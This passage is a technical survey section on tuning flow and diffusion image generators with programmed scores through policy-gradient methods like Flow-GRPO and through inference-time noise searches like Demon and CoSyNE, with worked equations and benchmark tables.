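DDPO can't train a flow model such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 with its usual sampler, which adds no randomness after the starting noise. The spread $\sigma_t$ is therefore zero, and the formula for the step gradient divides by it. Liu and colleagues add that other ways of calculating the probabilities take too much computation, and that varying only the starting noise gives the generator too little to explore. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes much of the research on training flow models with live feedback as a search for ways to make such updates computable.

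Flow-GRPO replaces the sampler during training with one that takes random steps. For a step of size δ towards the finished picture, with v as the network's predicted direction and ε as fresh noise,

$$x_{t-\delta} = x_t - \left[ v + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v\big) \right] \delta + \sigma_t \sqrt{\delta}\; \epsilon$$

Without the terms that contain $\sigma_t$, this is the ordinary step. The expression $x_t + (1-t)v$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the array, as substituting the blend $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ shows. The new sampler removes slightly more of this noise than the ordinary step does, then adds fresh noise to make up for it.

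The extra subtraction removes about as much variance as the fresh noise adds. Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ with a = 0.7, so $\sigma_t$ is 0.7 halfway through. With a step size of 0.1, the sampler subtracts an extra 4.9% of the estimated noise there, which lowers the variance of each number by about 0.049, and then adds fresh noise with a variance of 0.049. In the limit of small steps, the arrays at every noise level have the same distribution as before, and with 40 steps the pictures from the two samplers look the same. The next array is now drawn from a normal distribution with a known centre and spread, so the policy gradient works again.

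The constant a controls how much the pictures vary. In the text-rendering task, learning was slow at a = 0.1 and fastest at about 0.7, and raising a to 1.0 brought no further benefit. With much more noise than that, the pictures became so poor that they all scored zero and training failed.

Most of the computation goes into generating pictures, so Liu and colleagues also cut the number of denoising steps from 40 to 10 during training. This made training more than four times as fast on all their tasks without lowering the final score. Going down to 5 steps brought no reliable gain. The finished generator still uses 40 steps.

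Flow-GRPO can learn from ten-step pictures despite their blurred details and shifted colours, because it only compares pictures with others made in the same way. A blurred sign that reads OPEN still scores above a blurred sign that reads OPFN, provided the text reader can recognise the letters in both. A developer should therefore run the checks on the scorer with ten-step pictures too.

### One update with four signs

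The GRPO in the name stands for group relative policy optimization, a method from language-model training. Older methods often train a second network to predict what score to expect for a prompt. GRPO instead generates a group of G pictures for the prompt and uses their average. The advantage of picture i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and training maximises the clipped terms averaged over all pictures and steps, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the original generator:

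$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t^i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t^i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

Suppose the generator makes four pictures for "a sign that says OPEN", and the text reader's transcriptions score 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. The mean score is 0.5625. The average squared difference from the mean is 0.1367, so the population standard deviation is 0.370.

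| Transcription | Score | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 1 | 0.4375 | 1.18 |
| OPFN | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.51 |
| OFN | 0.5 | −0.0625 | −0.17 |
| SALE | 0 | −0.5625 | −1.52 |

All ten steps that produced the OPEN picture get an advantage of 1.18, so the update moves each of the network's predictions toward the number the sampler drew. The steps that produced SALE get −1.52, so the update moves those predictions away from the numbers drawn. OFN has little effect on the update because its score is close to average.

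The update also encourages the misspelled OPFN because it scores above its group's average. As the generator improves, the update starts to discourage it. In a group with three correct signs and one OPFN, the mean is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.108, so OPFN gets an advantage of −1.73.

### When the scores are equal

If all four signs had scored 0.75, all four advantages would be zero, so a group whose scores all tie provides no signal for updating the weights. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero in this case.

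Nearly equal scores cause a less obvious problem, because dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. The scores 0.91, 0.9075, 0.905 and 0.90 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. Tiny, noisy differences between a VLM's scores can therefore change the generator's weights as much as real ones. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) still subtracts the mean for each prompt but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so groups with nearly equal scores have little effect.

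Flow-GRPO generates a group of 24 pictures per prompt, and on hard prompts most groups receive only zero scores. If the generator succeeds 1% of the time and the score is pass or fail, 79% of groups contain no success. When a group contains exactly one, that picture gets an advantage of 4.8 and each failure gets −0.21. The large influence of that one picture is useful if the success is real, but a wrong picture that the scorer accepts by mistake has the same influence.

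If a score gives no partial credit, a prompt that never succeeds provides no training signal, however long training lasts. It can improve only through training on other prompts, because all prompts share the same weights. Black and colleagues' generator learned to draw a dolphin on a bike this way. A developer with such a prompt should therefore add easier, related prompts or use a score that gives partial credit.

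Liu and colleagues chose their mix of training prompts with this in mind. Of every 17 GenEval-style prompts, 7 were about position, 5 about counting, 3 about attribute binding, 1 about colours and 1 about pairs of objects. They left out prompts about single objects because the original generator already got 98% of those right.

### What Flow-GRPO gained

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 24 data-centre graphics cards, updating only a small set of added weights (LoRA). The model's GenEval accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95.

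| GenEval category | Original generator | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |

Separate runs raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 and the average PickScore from 21.72 to 23.31. The same algorithm, using almost the same settings, therefore worked with a detector, a text reader and a preference predictor.

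These gains are large, but each is on the score that the generator was trained on. The GenEval run used the benchmark's own detector and prompt templates, and Liu and colleagues removed only the test prompts from the training set. They report that the result beats GPT-4o's 0.84, but the comparison is uneven because Flow-GRPO was trained on the test's scoring rules. The largest gain was in position, which is scored only by comparing the boxes around objects.

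Liu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison of update rules on both PickScore and GenEval. Every method generated the same number of pictures per group, and the methods differed only in how they used the scores. Filtered fine-tuning trained on the best picture in each group, weighted training used all of them with softmax weights, and DPO treated the best picture as preferred and the worst as rejected. Each method had an offline version, in which the original generator made all the pictures, and an online version, which switched to the generator's latest weights every 40 steps.

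Flow-GRPO clearly beat all the other methods. Online DPO came second, though training could collapse when its β was too small. Filtered fine-tuning improved over time, while weighted training didn't, which agrees with the 2023 result. The methods probably rank in this order because of how much of each group they use. Filtered fine-tuning uses only one of the 24 pictures and never learns what to avoid, while DPO uses two.

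### Regression on score differences

DPO also ignores the size of the difference between two scores. It treats OPEN against OPFN exactly like OPEN against SALE. PRDP (proximal reward difference prediction), a method from 2024, uses the difference itself. It starts from the same fact as D3PO, that the ideal tuned generator's log-probabilities, relative to the original, reveal the value of a picture up to a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when one subtracts the values of two pictures a and b for the same prompt, so the two sides should match:

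$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \Big[ (r_a - r_b) - \beta\,(L_a - L_b) \Big]^2, \qquad L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

With β = 0.1, the score difference of 0.25 between OPEN and OPFN means that their values of L should differ by 2.5. The scores of OPEN and SALE differ by 1, so their values of L should differ by 10. The method turns reinforcement learning into ordinary regression with a definite target, and it accepts any black-box score. But it needs step probabilities from both the generator and its original version. Liu and colleagues didn't include the method in their comparison, so it is unclear how it would perform against Flow-GRPO.

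### Keeping the best pictures

Flow-GRPO discards its pictures after each round, including rare successes on hard prompts, and training can take thousands of GPU hours. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores some of the pictures and reuses them.

1. After each round, the program takes the highest-scoring picture in each group. It saves the picture with all its denoising steps and their probabilities if it beats the lowest-scoring one in the store. The store holds at most one picture per prompt.
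2. Stored scores decline with age, so newer pictures gradually replace older ones.
3. In later rounds, some of the prompts come from the store. For these, the generator makes G − 1 new pictures, and the stored picture completes the group.

The stored picture came from an older generator, so its probabilities need a correction. Zhang and colleagues leave the ratio $\rho_t$ unchanged and multiply the picture's whole contribution by the chain's probability under the generator at the start of the round, divided by its probability under the older generator. When the older generator's probability was put into $\rho_t$ instead, the ratio was often far from 1, and clipping removed more than 40% of the stored samples. Their correction cut the share of clipped samples to 11.8%.

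The last denoising steps need separate treatment because their spread is tiny. If a prediction has shifted by 0.01 since the program stored the picture, the probability of a number drawn exactly at the old prediction falls by about 0.1% when the spread is 0.2, but by 86% when the spread is 0.005. Late steps would therefore dominate the correction, so *OP-GRPO* uses the stored steps only up to a certain point and has the current generator finish the picture.

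Averaged over several tasks, the method reached Flow-GRPO's final performance in 34.2% of the training steps. After 1,020 steps, its GenEval score was 0.88, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO. Their best scores were almost the same, at 0.96 and 0.95. The method needs fewer steps because the stored pictures provide a good example in groups that might otherwise have none. The saving can't come from generating fewer pictures, because each stored picture replaces only one member of a group.

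With 5% stored pictures, training was only 23.1% faster. Higher proportions sped it up more but could make it unstable or even cause it to diverge. Training also diverged without the correction for older pictures. Storing pictures doesn't help with a prompt that has never succeeded, because there are no good pictures to store.

### Training on re-noised pictures

Instead of using step probabilities, another group of methods takes a finished picture $\hat{x}$, adds fresh noise to it as in the generator's original training, and has the network predict the direction from picture to noise. Lin and colleagues describe two of these methods.

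Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) multiplies the ordinary training loss by the picture's advantage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWM}}(\theta) = A\, \big\| v_\theta(x_t, t) - (\epsilon - \hat{x}) \big\|^2, \qquad x_t = (1-t)\,\hat{x} + t\,\epsilon$$

The OPEN sign has an advantage of 1.18, so the network trains on it as normal, with slightly more weight. The negative advantage for SALE reverses the update and pushes the network away from that picture. The method resembles reward-weighted regression, but weights in reward-weighted regression are never negative, so they can't teach the generator what to avoid. Negative weights can, but they also let the network lower the loss without limit by making its predictions for SALE worse and worse. The version Lin and colleagues tested prevents this with a form of clipping.

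DiffusionNFT handles low-scoring pictures differently. It compares the current network $v_\theta$ with the frozen copy $v_{\text{old}}$ that generated the pictures, and forms two predictions on opposite sides of the copy:

$$v^{+} = v_{\text{old}} + \beta(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}), \qquad v^{-} = v_{\text{old}} - \beta(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NFT}}(\theta) = w\, \big\| v^{+} - (\epsilon - \hat{x}) \big\|^2 + (1-w)\, \big\| v^{-} - (\epsilon - \hat{x}) \big\|^2$$

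The weight w is the advantage rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If advantages are clipped to the range from −1 to 1, the four signs get weights of 1, 0.75, 0.42 and 0. OPEN has a weight of 1, so only the first term counts, and it pulls $v_\theta$ towards the picture. SALE has a weight of 0, so only the second term counts. It pulls the mirror-image prediction $v^{-}$ towards the SALE picture, which moves $v_\theta$ the opposite way. For a picture of average quality, w is 0.5 and the two pulls cancel. Both terms are squared errors, so the loss can't fall below zero.

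Both methods work with the usual deterministic sampler, and the developer needs to keep only the finished images and their scores, not the intermediate denoising steps.

### Generators that take four steps

Developers can further reduce the compute needed to generate pictures by training a few-step generator to copy an ordinary one, so that it gets from noise to picture in one to four steps. Its network has learned the average direction over a long stretch of the path, while Flow-GRPO, AWM and DiffusionNFT all require the direction at a single point. Lin and colleagues adapted all three methods to few-step generators, and each adapted version did better on GenEval 2 than the original method did when the average direction was simply substituted. Their approach also removes the need for the surrogate reward model that Luo and colleagues had trained to handle fast generators.

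There are two ways to recover the direction at a point. One is to calculate it from the generator itself, which requires extra network calls. The other is to train an auxiliary network on the generator's pictures. Both were tested on a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with text accuracy as the score and 1,152 pictures per round. Text accuracy was 0.498 before training.

| Method, adapted to four steps | Seconds per round | Accuracy after 100 rounds | Accuracy after 200 rounds |
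|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 451 | 0.645 | 0.776 |
| AWM, direction from the generator | 496 | 0.661 | 0.802 |
| AWM, auxiliary network | 342 | 0.820 | 0.936 |
| DiffusionNFT, direction from the generator | 483 | 0.850 | 0.934 |
| DiffusionNFT, auxiliary network | 346 | 0.829 | 0.897 |

Flow-GRPO learned most slowly in this experiment, which tested an adaptation of it rather than the original. The faster methods caused larger drops in the average score from HPSv3, a preference predictor not used in training. After 100 rounds, the two versions of DiffusionNFT had similar text accuracy, but the HPSv3 score had fallen from 12.86 to 10.64 without the auxiliary network and to 7.58 with it. AWM with the auxiliary network had the highest text accuracy, but its HPSv3 score had fallen to 5.05 after 200 rounds.

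When the generator is fast, a slow scorer takes up a larger share of the training time. Two hundred rounds require 230,400 scores. A VLM that took 1.6 seconds per picture, like mPLUG in the TIFA experiments, would need 102 hours to produce them on a single processor, while the whole training run takes 19 to 28 hours.

### When the score has a gradient

The main alternative to using scores alone is to update the generator's weights with the score's gradient, as AlignProp and ReFL do. AlignProp backpropagates the gradient through the sampling steps, so it has to store or recompute their intermediate results, which takes memory or time.

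These methods can't train on text accuracy, so Lin and colleagues left ReFL out of their text experiment. They included it in a second experiment, which used the sum of CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore as the score. Over 400 rounds, ReFL raised the sum from 1.450 to 1.623 in 24 hours. The best method that used only the scores, DiffusionNFT with the auxiliary network, reached 1.519 in 36 hours. On GenEval 2, which neither had trained on, ReFL rose from 0.363 to 0.452 and DiffusionNFT to 0.412. DiffusionNFT scored slightly higher on HPSv3, with 13.49 to ReFL's 13.24.

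Treating a score as a black box wastes information if the score is a sum of neural networks. Sometimes, though, even a neural network has to be treated as a black box. In an experiment on video generators, Lin and colleagues used a scorer whose software accepts only saved video files, so no gradient could pass from the score to the generator.

| Method | What it needs besides the scores | Main cost or limit |
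|---|---|---|
| DDPO | A random sampler and the probability of each step | New pictures every few updates |
| Flow-GRPO | The same, and a group of pictures for each prompt | Up to thousands of GPU hours; no signal from tied groups |
| Filtered or weighted fine-tuning | Ordinary training code | Learns little from poor pictures; lost to policy gradients in both comparisons |
| DPO on the best and worst pictures | Step probabilities or an approximation, and a copy of the original generator | Ignores the size of the difference and the rest of the group |
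| PRDP | Step probabilities from the generator and its original version | No direct comparison with Flow-GRPO |
| AWM and DiffusionNFT | Finished pictures and a copy of the generator that made them | Can damage quality quickly, at least in four-step generators |
| OP-GRPO | A store of good pictures with their steps and probabilities | Unstable with too many stored pictures |
| *FewStepRL* versions | A few-step generator, and extra network calls or an auxiliary network | The generator needs separate training first |
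| AlignProp and ReFL | A gradient from the score | Can't use edit distances, object counts or file size |

Flow-GRPO is the sensible starting point for a score that only a program can compute, because it has the most published results. DiffusionNFT is worth trying next if generating images takes too long.

### Use in released generators

Lin and colleagues call reinforcement learning a standard way to refine diffusion models after their main training. Their claim also covers training with learned reward models, and there is less public evidence of released generators trained on programmed scores. BLIP3o-NEXT and Lance are two examples. Flow-GRPO takes its spelling formula from the 2025 technical report on Seedream 2.0, a Chinese and English image generator, but the formula may have been used there only to measure spelling, not to train the model.

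Companies are interested in this approach. Flow-GRPO has co-authors at Kuaishou, *OP-GRPO* at Huawei and *FewStepRL* at Tencent. In their image experiments, all three papers tuned only Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model from another company, so the results aren't evidence of how these firms train their own products.

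## Searching for better images without changing the generator

A developer who needs one correct image of an OPEN sign has little reason to train a generator for it. The developer can instead leave the weights unchanged, generate many candidate images, and use their scores to pick a good one or steer towards a better one.

### Best-of-N

The simplest search generates N pictures for a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. If each picture succeeds with probability p and the scorer makes no mistakes, the chance of at least one success is

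$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If each picture has a 20% chance of success, a batch of 16 contains at least one success 97% of the time. At a 1% chance, that falls to 15%, and reaching 95% takes 299 pictures. Generating more pictures also has diminishing returns when scores are continuous. If a generator's scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 pictures is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.24 above it.

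Best-of-N can move the results only so far from what the generator normally produces. Suppose that no two pictures tie, and let u be the share of the generator's pictures that score below a given one. That picture has to beat N − 1 others, so it becomes $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the pictures that best-of-N keeps gives the KL divergence, the measure that Flow-GRPO uses in its penalty:

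$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when N is 16. Tied scores reduce the divergence, so the formula gives an upper limit. With a pass-or-fail score, for example, best-of-16 diverges by 1.44 nats when 20% of the generator's images pass and by 0.27 nats when 1% pass.

The ratio itself is easier to use because it never exceeds N. If the generator makes some odd kind of picture once in 10,000 draws, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in 10,000. Training has no such cap, so pictures that exploit the feedback function can go from rare to common. The cap doesn't help if such pictures are already common. If 5% of a generator's pictures of signs show flat lettering on an empty background, and these score highest, best-of-16 returns one of them 56% of the time.

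### Adjusting the noise

Best-of-N makes no use of the scores of the pictures it discards. More efficient searches do, and they rely on the fact that everything random about a picture comes from the noise. With the weights and the prompt fixed, the sampler is a function M that turns noise z into a picture. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning-Free Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, therefore search for the noise that gives the highest score:

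$$\max_z\ r(M(z), c)$$

For a deterministic sampler, z is the starting array, and for a random one it also includes the fresh noise at each step. Tang and colleagues prefer search because tuning has to start again for each new score and may not carry over to prompts outside the training set, although search makes each picture take longer to generate. Their method can use a black-box scorer by estimating how the score responds to changes in the picture, but it needs access to the generator's internals to calculate the exact gradient from the picture back to the noise.

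Not every array works as noise. The length of a random array of d numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares) is nearly always close to √d, and a generator tends to produce poor pictures from arrays of other lengths. SDXL, a widely used open generator, works on arrays of 65,536 numbers, so their length should be about 256. Search methods often rescale the noise after every change to keep its length right. The right length isn't enough, though, because an array of 65,536 ones also has a length of 256 but isn't random. Tang and colleagues found that their search sometimes reached high-scoring pictures outside the generator's original distribution, so they added a penalty for improbable noise.

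### Choosing noise at each step

*Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons* (Yeh, Lee and Chen, 2025) presents Demon, a method that searches during sampling by repeating the same procedure at each denoising step.

1. The program draws K noise arrays, usually 16.
2. It tries a denoising step with each array, finishes the picture from there with a deterministic sampler, and scores the result.
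3. It gives each array a weight that depends on how far its score $R_k$ is from the average $\bar R$.
4. It adds up the weighted arrays, rescales the sum to the usual length, and takes the real denoising step with it.

In the better of the two versions, the weights and the combined noise are

$$b_k = \tanh\!\left(\frac{R_k - \bar R}{\tau}\right), \qquad z^* = \sqrt{d}\; \frac{\sum_k b_k z_k}{\big\| \sum_k b_k z_k \big\|}$$

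where τ is the standard deviation of the K scores. Suppose four arrays lead to scores of 6.2, 6.0, 5.8 and 5.6. Their weights are 0.87, 0.42, −0.42 and −0.87. A negative weight reverses the array. This makes sense because over a small step the change in score is roughly proportional to the noise, so if an array lowers the score, its reverse should raise it. All the arrays therefore contribute to the result, including the bad ones.

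The finished pictures in step 2 are only forecasts, because the later steps will add more noise. Yeh and colleagues found that the forecast score was typically off by about 0.40 points near the start of sampling and 0.08 near the end, so the early choices are the least reliable.

With T denoising steps, Demon needs about K × T score calls per image. Its main test used Stable Diffusion, simple animal prompts and the LAION aesthetics predictor. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion v1.4. The Demon rows also differ in a setting that controls how fast the sampler replaces old noise with new. This setting is 0.05 in the first three rows, 0.1 in the fourth and 0.5 in the last, so comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of K, T or the type of forecast.

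| Search | Approximate score calls | Minutes per picture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | over 800 | over 10 | about 6.5 |
| Demon, K = 16, T = 16 | 256 | 5.0 | 6.72 |
| Demon, K = 16, T = 32 | 512 | 9.7 | 7.07 |
| Demon, K = 16, T = 64 | 1,024 | 18.7 | 7.39 |
| Demon, K = 64, T = 64 | 4,096 | 79.1 | 8.57 |
| Demon with one-step forecasts, K = 16, T = 64 | 1,024 | 5.0 | 7.27 |

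Demon scores higher than best-of-N in less time and with fewer score calls, but reaching the highest score takes well over an hour for one picture. The last row replaces the slow forecasts with those of a consistency model, a fast generator that predicts the finished picture in a single step. This takes about a quarter of the time, but the score stays close only with the noise setting at 0.5. At 0.1, it scores 6.71, compared with 7.55 for the slow forecasts. On the larger SDXL, using 1,024 calls and the slow forecasts takes 94 minutes.

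The advantage is smaller on PickScore. For 20 prompts on SDXL, Demon raised the median score from 0.222 to 0.253 using 1,440 score calls, while best-of-N reached 0.243 by choosing from 1,440 independent pictures. Demon took three hours per picture and best-of-N took four.

Demon needs only rough comparisons, so a person can replace the scorer and pick a favourite from 16 forecasts at each step. Yeh and colleagues also replaced the scorer with commercial VLMs. The VLMs were better at choosing between two pictures than at picking the best eight of 16, so they had the VLMs compare pairs and used a sorting procedure to find the better half.

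### Breeding the starting noise

Demon has to control the sampler at every step. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2025) changes only the starting noise and treats the rest of the generator as a black box. Its most successful method is a genetic algorithm called CoSyNE.

1. The program draws 16 starting arrays, generates a picture from each and scores the pictures.
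2. It selects parents, favouring the arrays with high scores.
3. It makes each new array by taking every number at random from one of two parents. If the parents are independent random noise, so is the child, which keeps it at the right length.
4. It adds small random changes, scores the new pictures and starts the next round.

Fifteen rounds take about 240 score calls. Jajal and colleagues tested the method on the 200 prompts of DrawBench with Stable Diffusion v1.5. Random search used the same population and number of rounds, while hill climbing repeatedly tried small changes to the best array so far. "Median" in the table is the median over the pictures in the best population each search found.

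| Search | ImageReward, best picture | ImageReward, median | JPEG size, best picture | JPEG size, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.38 | 66.9 kB | 105.4 kB |
| Hill climbing | 1.46 | 0.97 | 53.3 kB | 62.8 kB |
| CoSyNE | 1.61 | 1.38 | 39.5 kB | 44.8 kB |

On ImageReward, CoSyNE improved the best picture's score by 0.20 over random search and the median score by a full point. The higher median should help someone who wants several good pictures for a prompt, but the pictures quickly become alike as the same few parents produce most of the offspring. SNES, an evolution strategy that shifts a normal distribution instead of breeding individual arrays, keeps more variety but needs more rounds.

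Each round took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long as a round of the simpler black-box searches. The gains depend on the generator. On a second set of prompts, CoSyNE raised the best ImageReward score from 1.72 to 1.82 with Stable Diffusion 3, but only from 1.67 to 1.69 with a fast version of PixArt-α. The score itself may partly explain the small gains, since hardly any picture in the DrawBench results exceeded 2.0.

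### Small moves in the noise

ZeNO (zeroth-order noise optimization) is for generators that turn noise into a picture in one step. These generators have no later steps for a method like Demon to steer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, start from one noise array z and make N slightly different copies, each with its own random part $\epsilon_n$:

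$$z_n = \sqrt{1-\beta}\; z + \sqrt{\beta}\; \epsilon_n$$

With β = 0.01, every copy is still very close to the original. The program generates and scores a picture from each copy, then averages the random parts, weighted by how far each score is above or below the mean:

$$u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (r_n - \bar r)\,\epsilon_n, \qquad z \leftarrow \sqrt{1-\beta}\; z + \sqrt{\beta}\; \epsilon + \eta\, u$$

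To get the new array, the program moves the current one in the direction u, adds some fresh noise ε, and rescales the result. This resembles a policy gradient, but it changes one noise array instead of the weights. As with a policy gradient, ties are a weakness, because if all N pictures score the same, u is zero and the search drifts at random.

The main experiments used 16 copies and 200 rounds, or 3,200 score calls for one picture. That is bearable with a one-step generator and a fast scorer, but with a VLM that takes 1.6 seconds per call, scoring alone would take 85 minutes.

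Kim and colleagues compared the two methods on GenEval's counting and position prompts, giving best-of-N the same number of generator calls. DMD2 and SDXL-Turbo are one-step generators based on SDXL.

| Search | Counting, DMD2 | Counting, SDXL-Turbo | Position, DMD2 | Position, SDXL-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 0.513 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| Best-of-N | 0.838 | 0.925 | 0.840 | 0.900 |
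| ZeNO | 0.950 | 0.963 | 0.760 | 0.680 |

ZeNO was better than best-of-N at counting and clearly worse at position. Kim and colleagues attribute the weakness at position to ZeNO's dependence on the starting array, since small changes to the noise rarely move a giraffe from the right of a car to the left. Best-of-N draws a new array each time. Starting ZeNO from the best of a few dozen random arrays would probably help.

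The aesthetic results look stronger, but the GenEval comparison is better evidence because two of the aesthetic scores seem inconsistent. On DMD2, ZeNO raised the score from 4.42 to 6.31, while best-of-N raised it only to 4.73. On SDXL-Turbo, best-of-N scored 4.65, which is below the 5.43 the generator scored without any search. Picking the highest-scoring of many images can't lower the average score, so the two SDXL-Turbo figures probably come from different conditions or contain an error.

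### Fitting a surrogate to past scores

When every score costs money, the number of calls to the feedback function matters more than the number of pictures generated. *Fast Direct* (Tan, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reduces these calls with a surrogate, a formula that takes little compute and predicts a new picture's score from the scores of earlier ones.

Their method builds on a way of steering the generator towards a given target picture $x^*$. The program generates a picture x, then moves the noise at every step in the same direction, from x towards the target:

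$$\epsilon_k \leftarrow \epsilon_k + \alpha\,(x^* - x)$$

It restores each array to its original length and repeats. The target can be a rough guess at a better picture, even one covered in noise, because the generator produces a clean picture that resembles it.

The surrogate supplies that guess. It is a Gaussian process, which predicts a score from earlier pictures according to their similarity to the new one. With X as the earlier pictures, s as their scores and k as the similarity function,

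$$\hat r(x) = k(x, X)^\top \big(K(X, X) + \lambda I\big)^{-1} s$$

K(X, X) holds the similarities among the earlier pictures, and λ allows for noise in the scores. The formula has a gradient even if the real score doesn't, so the program can take a step uphill from x and use the result as the target. In round i, it starts from new noise, makes i passes guided by the surrogate, gets one real score for the resulting picture, and adds both to the data.

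The test used 12 prompts that a fast version of SDXL usually fails, such as "Seven red apples arranged in a circle". Gemini 1.5 Flash rated how well each picture matched the prompt from 1 to 5. Fifty rounds with 32 pictures each took 1,600 scoring calls and about 6.4 hours, or 50 calls and 12 minutes per finished picture. Most of that time went into generating pictures that were never sent to Gemini, because 50 rounds involve 1,275 passes for each finished picture.

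Ratings came close to 5 on all 12 prompts. *Fast Direct* also tested DDPO, the policy gradient method, for 200 rounds on three of the prompts. The search needed 20 rounds on average to beat DDPO's best result. DDPO normally trains on far more pictures, so this shows only that search is better when there are few pictures to learn from. No other judge checked the pictures, and a rating from 1 to 5 is coarse.

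Like a reward model, the surrogate learns from scored pictures to predict the scores of new ones. In the main experiment, it mostly saves computation. It covers only one prompt, and the real scorer's ratings correct it after every round. If it wrongly predicts a 5 for a ring of six apples, Gemini's lower rating goes into the data for the next round.

Another experiment comes much closer to using a reward model. *Fast Direct* fitted the surrogate to file sizes or aesthetic scores for pictures of 45 kinds of animal, froze it, and used it to guide pictures of 16 other kinds without calling the scorer again. The frozen surrogate was the only source of feedback, so its errors went uncorrected. If the scores had come from people, it would be an ordinary reward model. A developer who wants to avoid reward-model errors should keep calling the real scorer.

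### Several scores at once

A search can combine scores without retraining. Yeh and colleagues ran Demon with each of four preference predictors and with a scaled sum of all four. Each best-of-N entry is the best result on that score alone, using the same 18 minutes of computation.

| What the search maximised | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Stable Diffusion v1.4) | 5.34 | 0.00 | 0.202 | 0.216 |
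| Aesthetic score | 7.35 | −0.03 | 0.211 | 0.257 |
| ImageReward | 5.96 | 1.95 | 0.216 | 0.286 |
| HPSv2 | 5.98 | 1.51 | 0.228 | 0.367 |
| Sum of all four | 6.53 | 1.81 | 0.236 | 0.356 |
| Best-of-N on each score | 6.32 | 1.69 | 0.218 | 0.291 |

Maximising the sum gives an aesthetic score 0.82 points lower than maximising that score alone, and the other scores are only slightly lower than when each is maximised alone. It also beats best-of-N in every column. The second row shows the danger of maximising a single score, because the aesthetic score rose by two points while ImageReward, which unlike the aesthetic score takes the prompt into account, did not improve.

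In a survey, 101 people ranked pictures found using the combined score well above the original generator's, both for looks and for matching the prompt. When the survey compared scores, people ranked pictures found using HPSv2 alone above those from the combined score. Each part of the survey used only three sets of pictures, so the order of the scores could easily change with other prompts.

PickScore varies by hundredths in this table and the aesthetic score by whole points, so PickScore would barely affect a plain sum. Dividing each score by its standard deviation across ordinary samples before adding the scores is a reasonable start. If one requirement is strict, such as correct spelling, it is safer to discard the pictures that fail it and rank the rest by the other scores.

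### Whether search games the score less

Yeh and colleagues say that Demon is less prone to gaming the scorer because it doesn't use the scorer's gradient. They compared it with DOODL, a search method that does use the gradient. When both maximised the aesthetic score for 18 minutes, ImageReward barely changed under Demon (−0.03) but fell to −0.68 under DOODL. This supports avoiding the gradient in search, but it isn't evidence about policy gradient training, which doesn't use the scorer's gradient either. The comparison between *Fast Direct* and DDPO can't show which of them is less prone to gaming, because it used only the ratings that both methods were maximising.

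Search can improve a score without improving the images. When Jajal and colleagues minimised JPEG size with PGPE, another evolution strategy, the best files averaged 18.3 kB, less than half of CoSyNE's 39.5 kB, but many of the pictures were nearly monochrome and left out what the prompt asked for. The generator's weights never changed, so it could already draw simple, empty pictures, and the search only had to find the noise that produces them.

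Of these searches, only best-of-N with a modest N firmly limits how far the score can be gamed. The others can keep moving towards improbable noise for as long as they run. Gaming during a search affects only the images from that search, and a developer can discard them and change the score. If the generator is trained on the score instead, gaming affects every later image until somebody restores the old weights.

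### Choosing between search and training

The choice between training and search usually depends on how many pictures are needed. Training takes a lot of work up front and then adds almost nothing to the time per picture, while search repeats its work for every new picture. The four-step spelling runs by Lin and colleagues used 230,400 scores each. The table shows how many pictures each search can make with the same number of scores.

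| Search | What the developer has to control | Score calls per picture | Pictures for 230,400 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | Only the prompt | 16 | 14,400 |
| *Fast Direct* | Noise at every step | 50, in batches of 32 | 4,608 |
| CoSyNE | Starting noise | 240 | 960 |
| Demon, K = 16, T = 64 | Noise at every step | about 1,024 | 225 |
| ZeNO | Starting noise | 3,200 | 72 |

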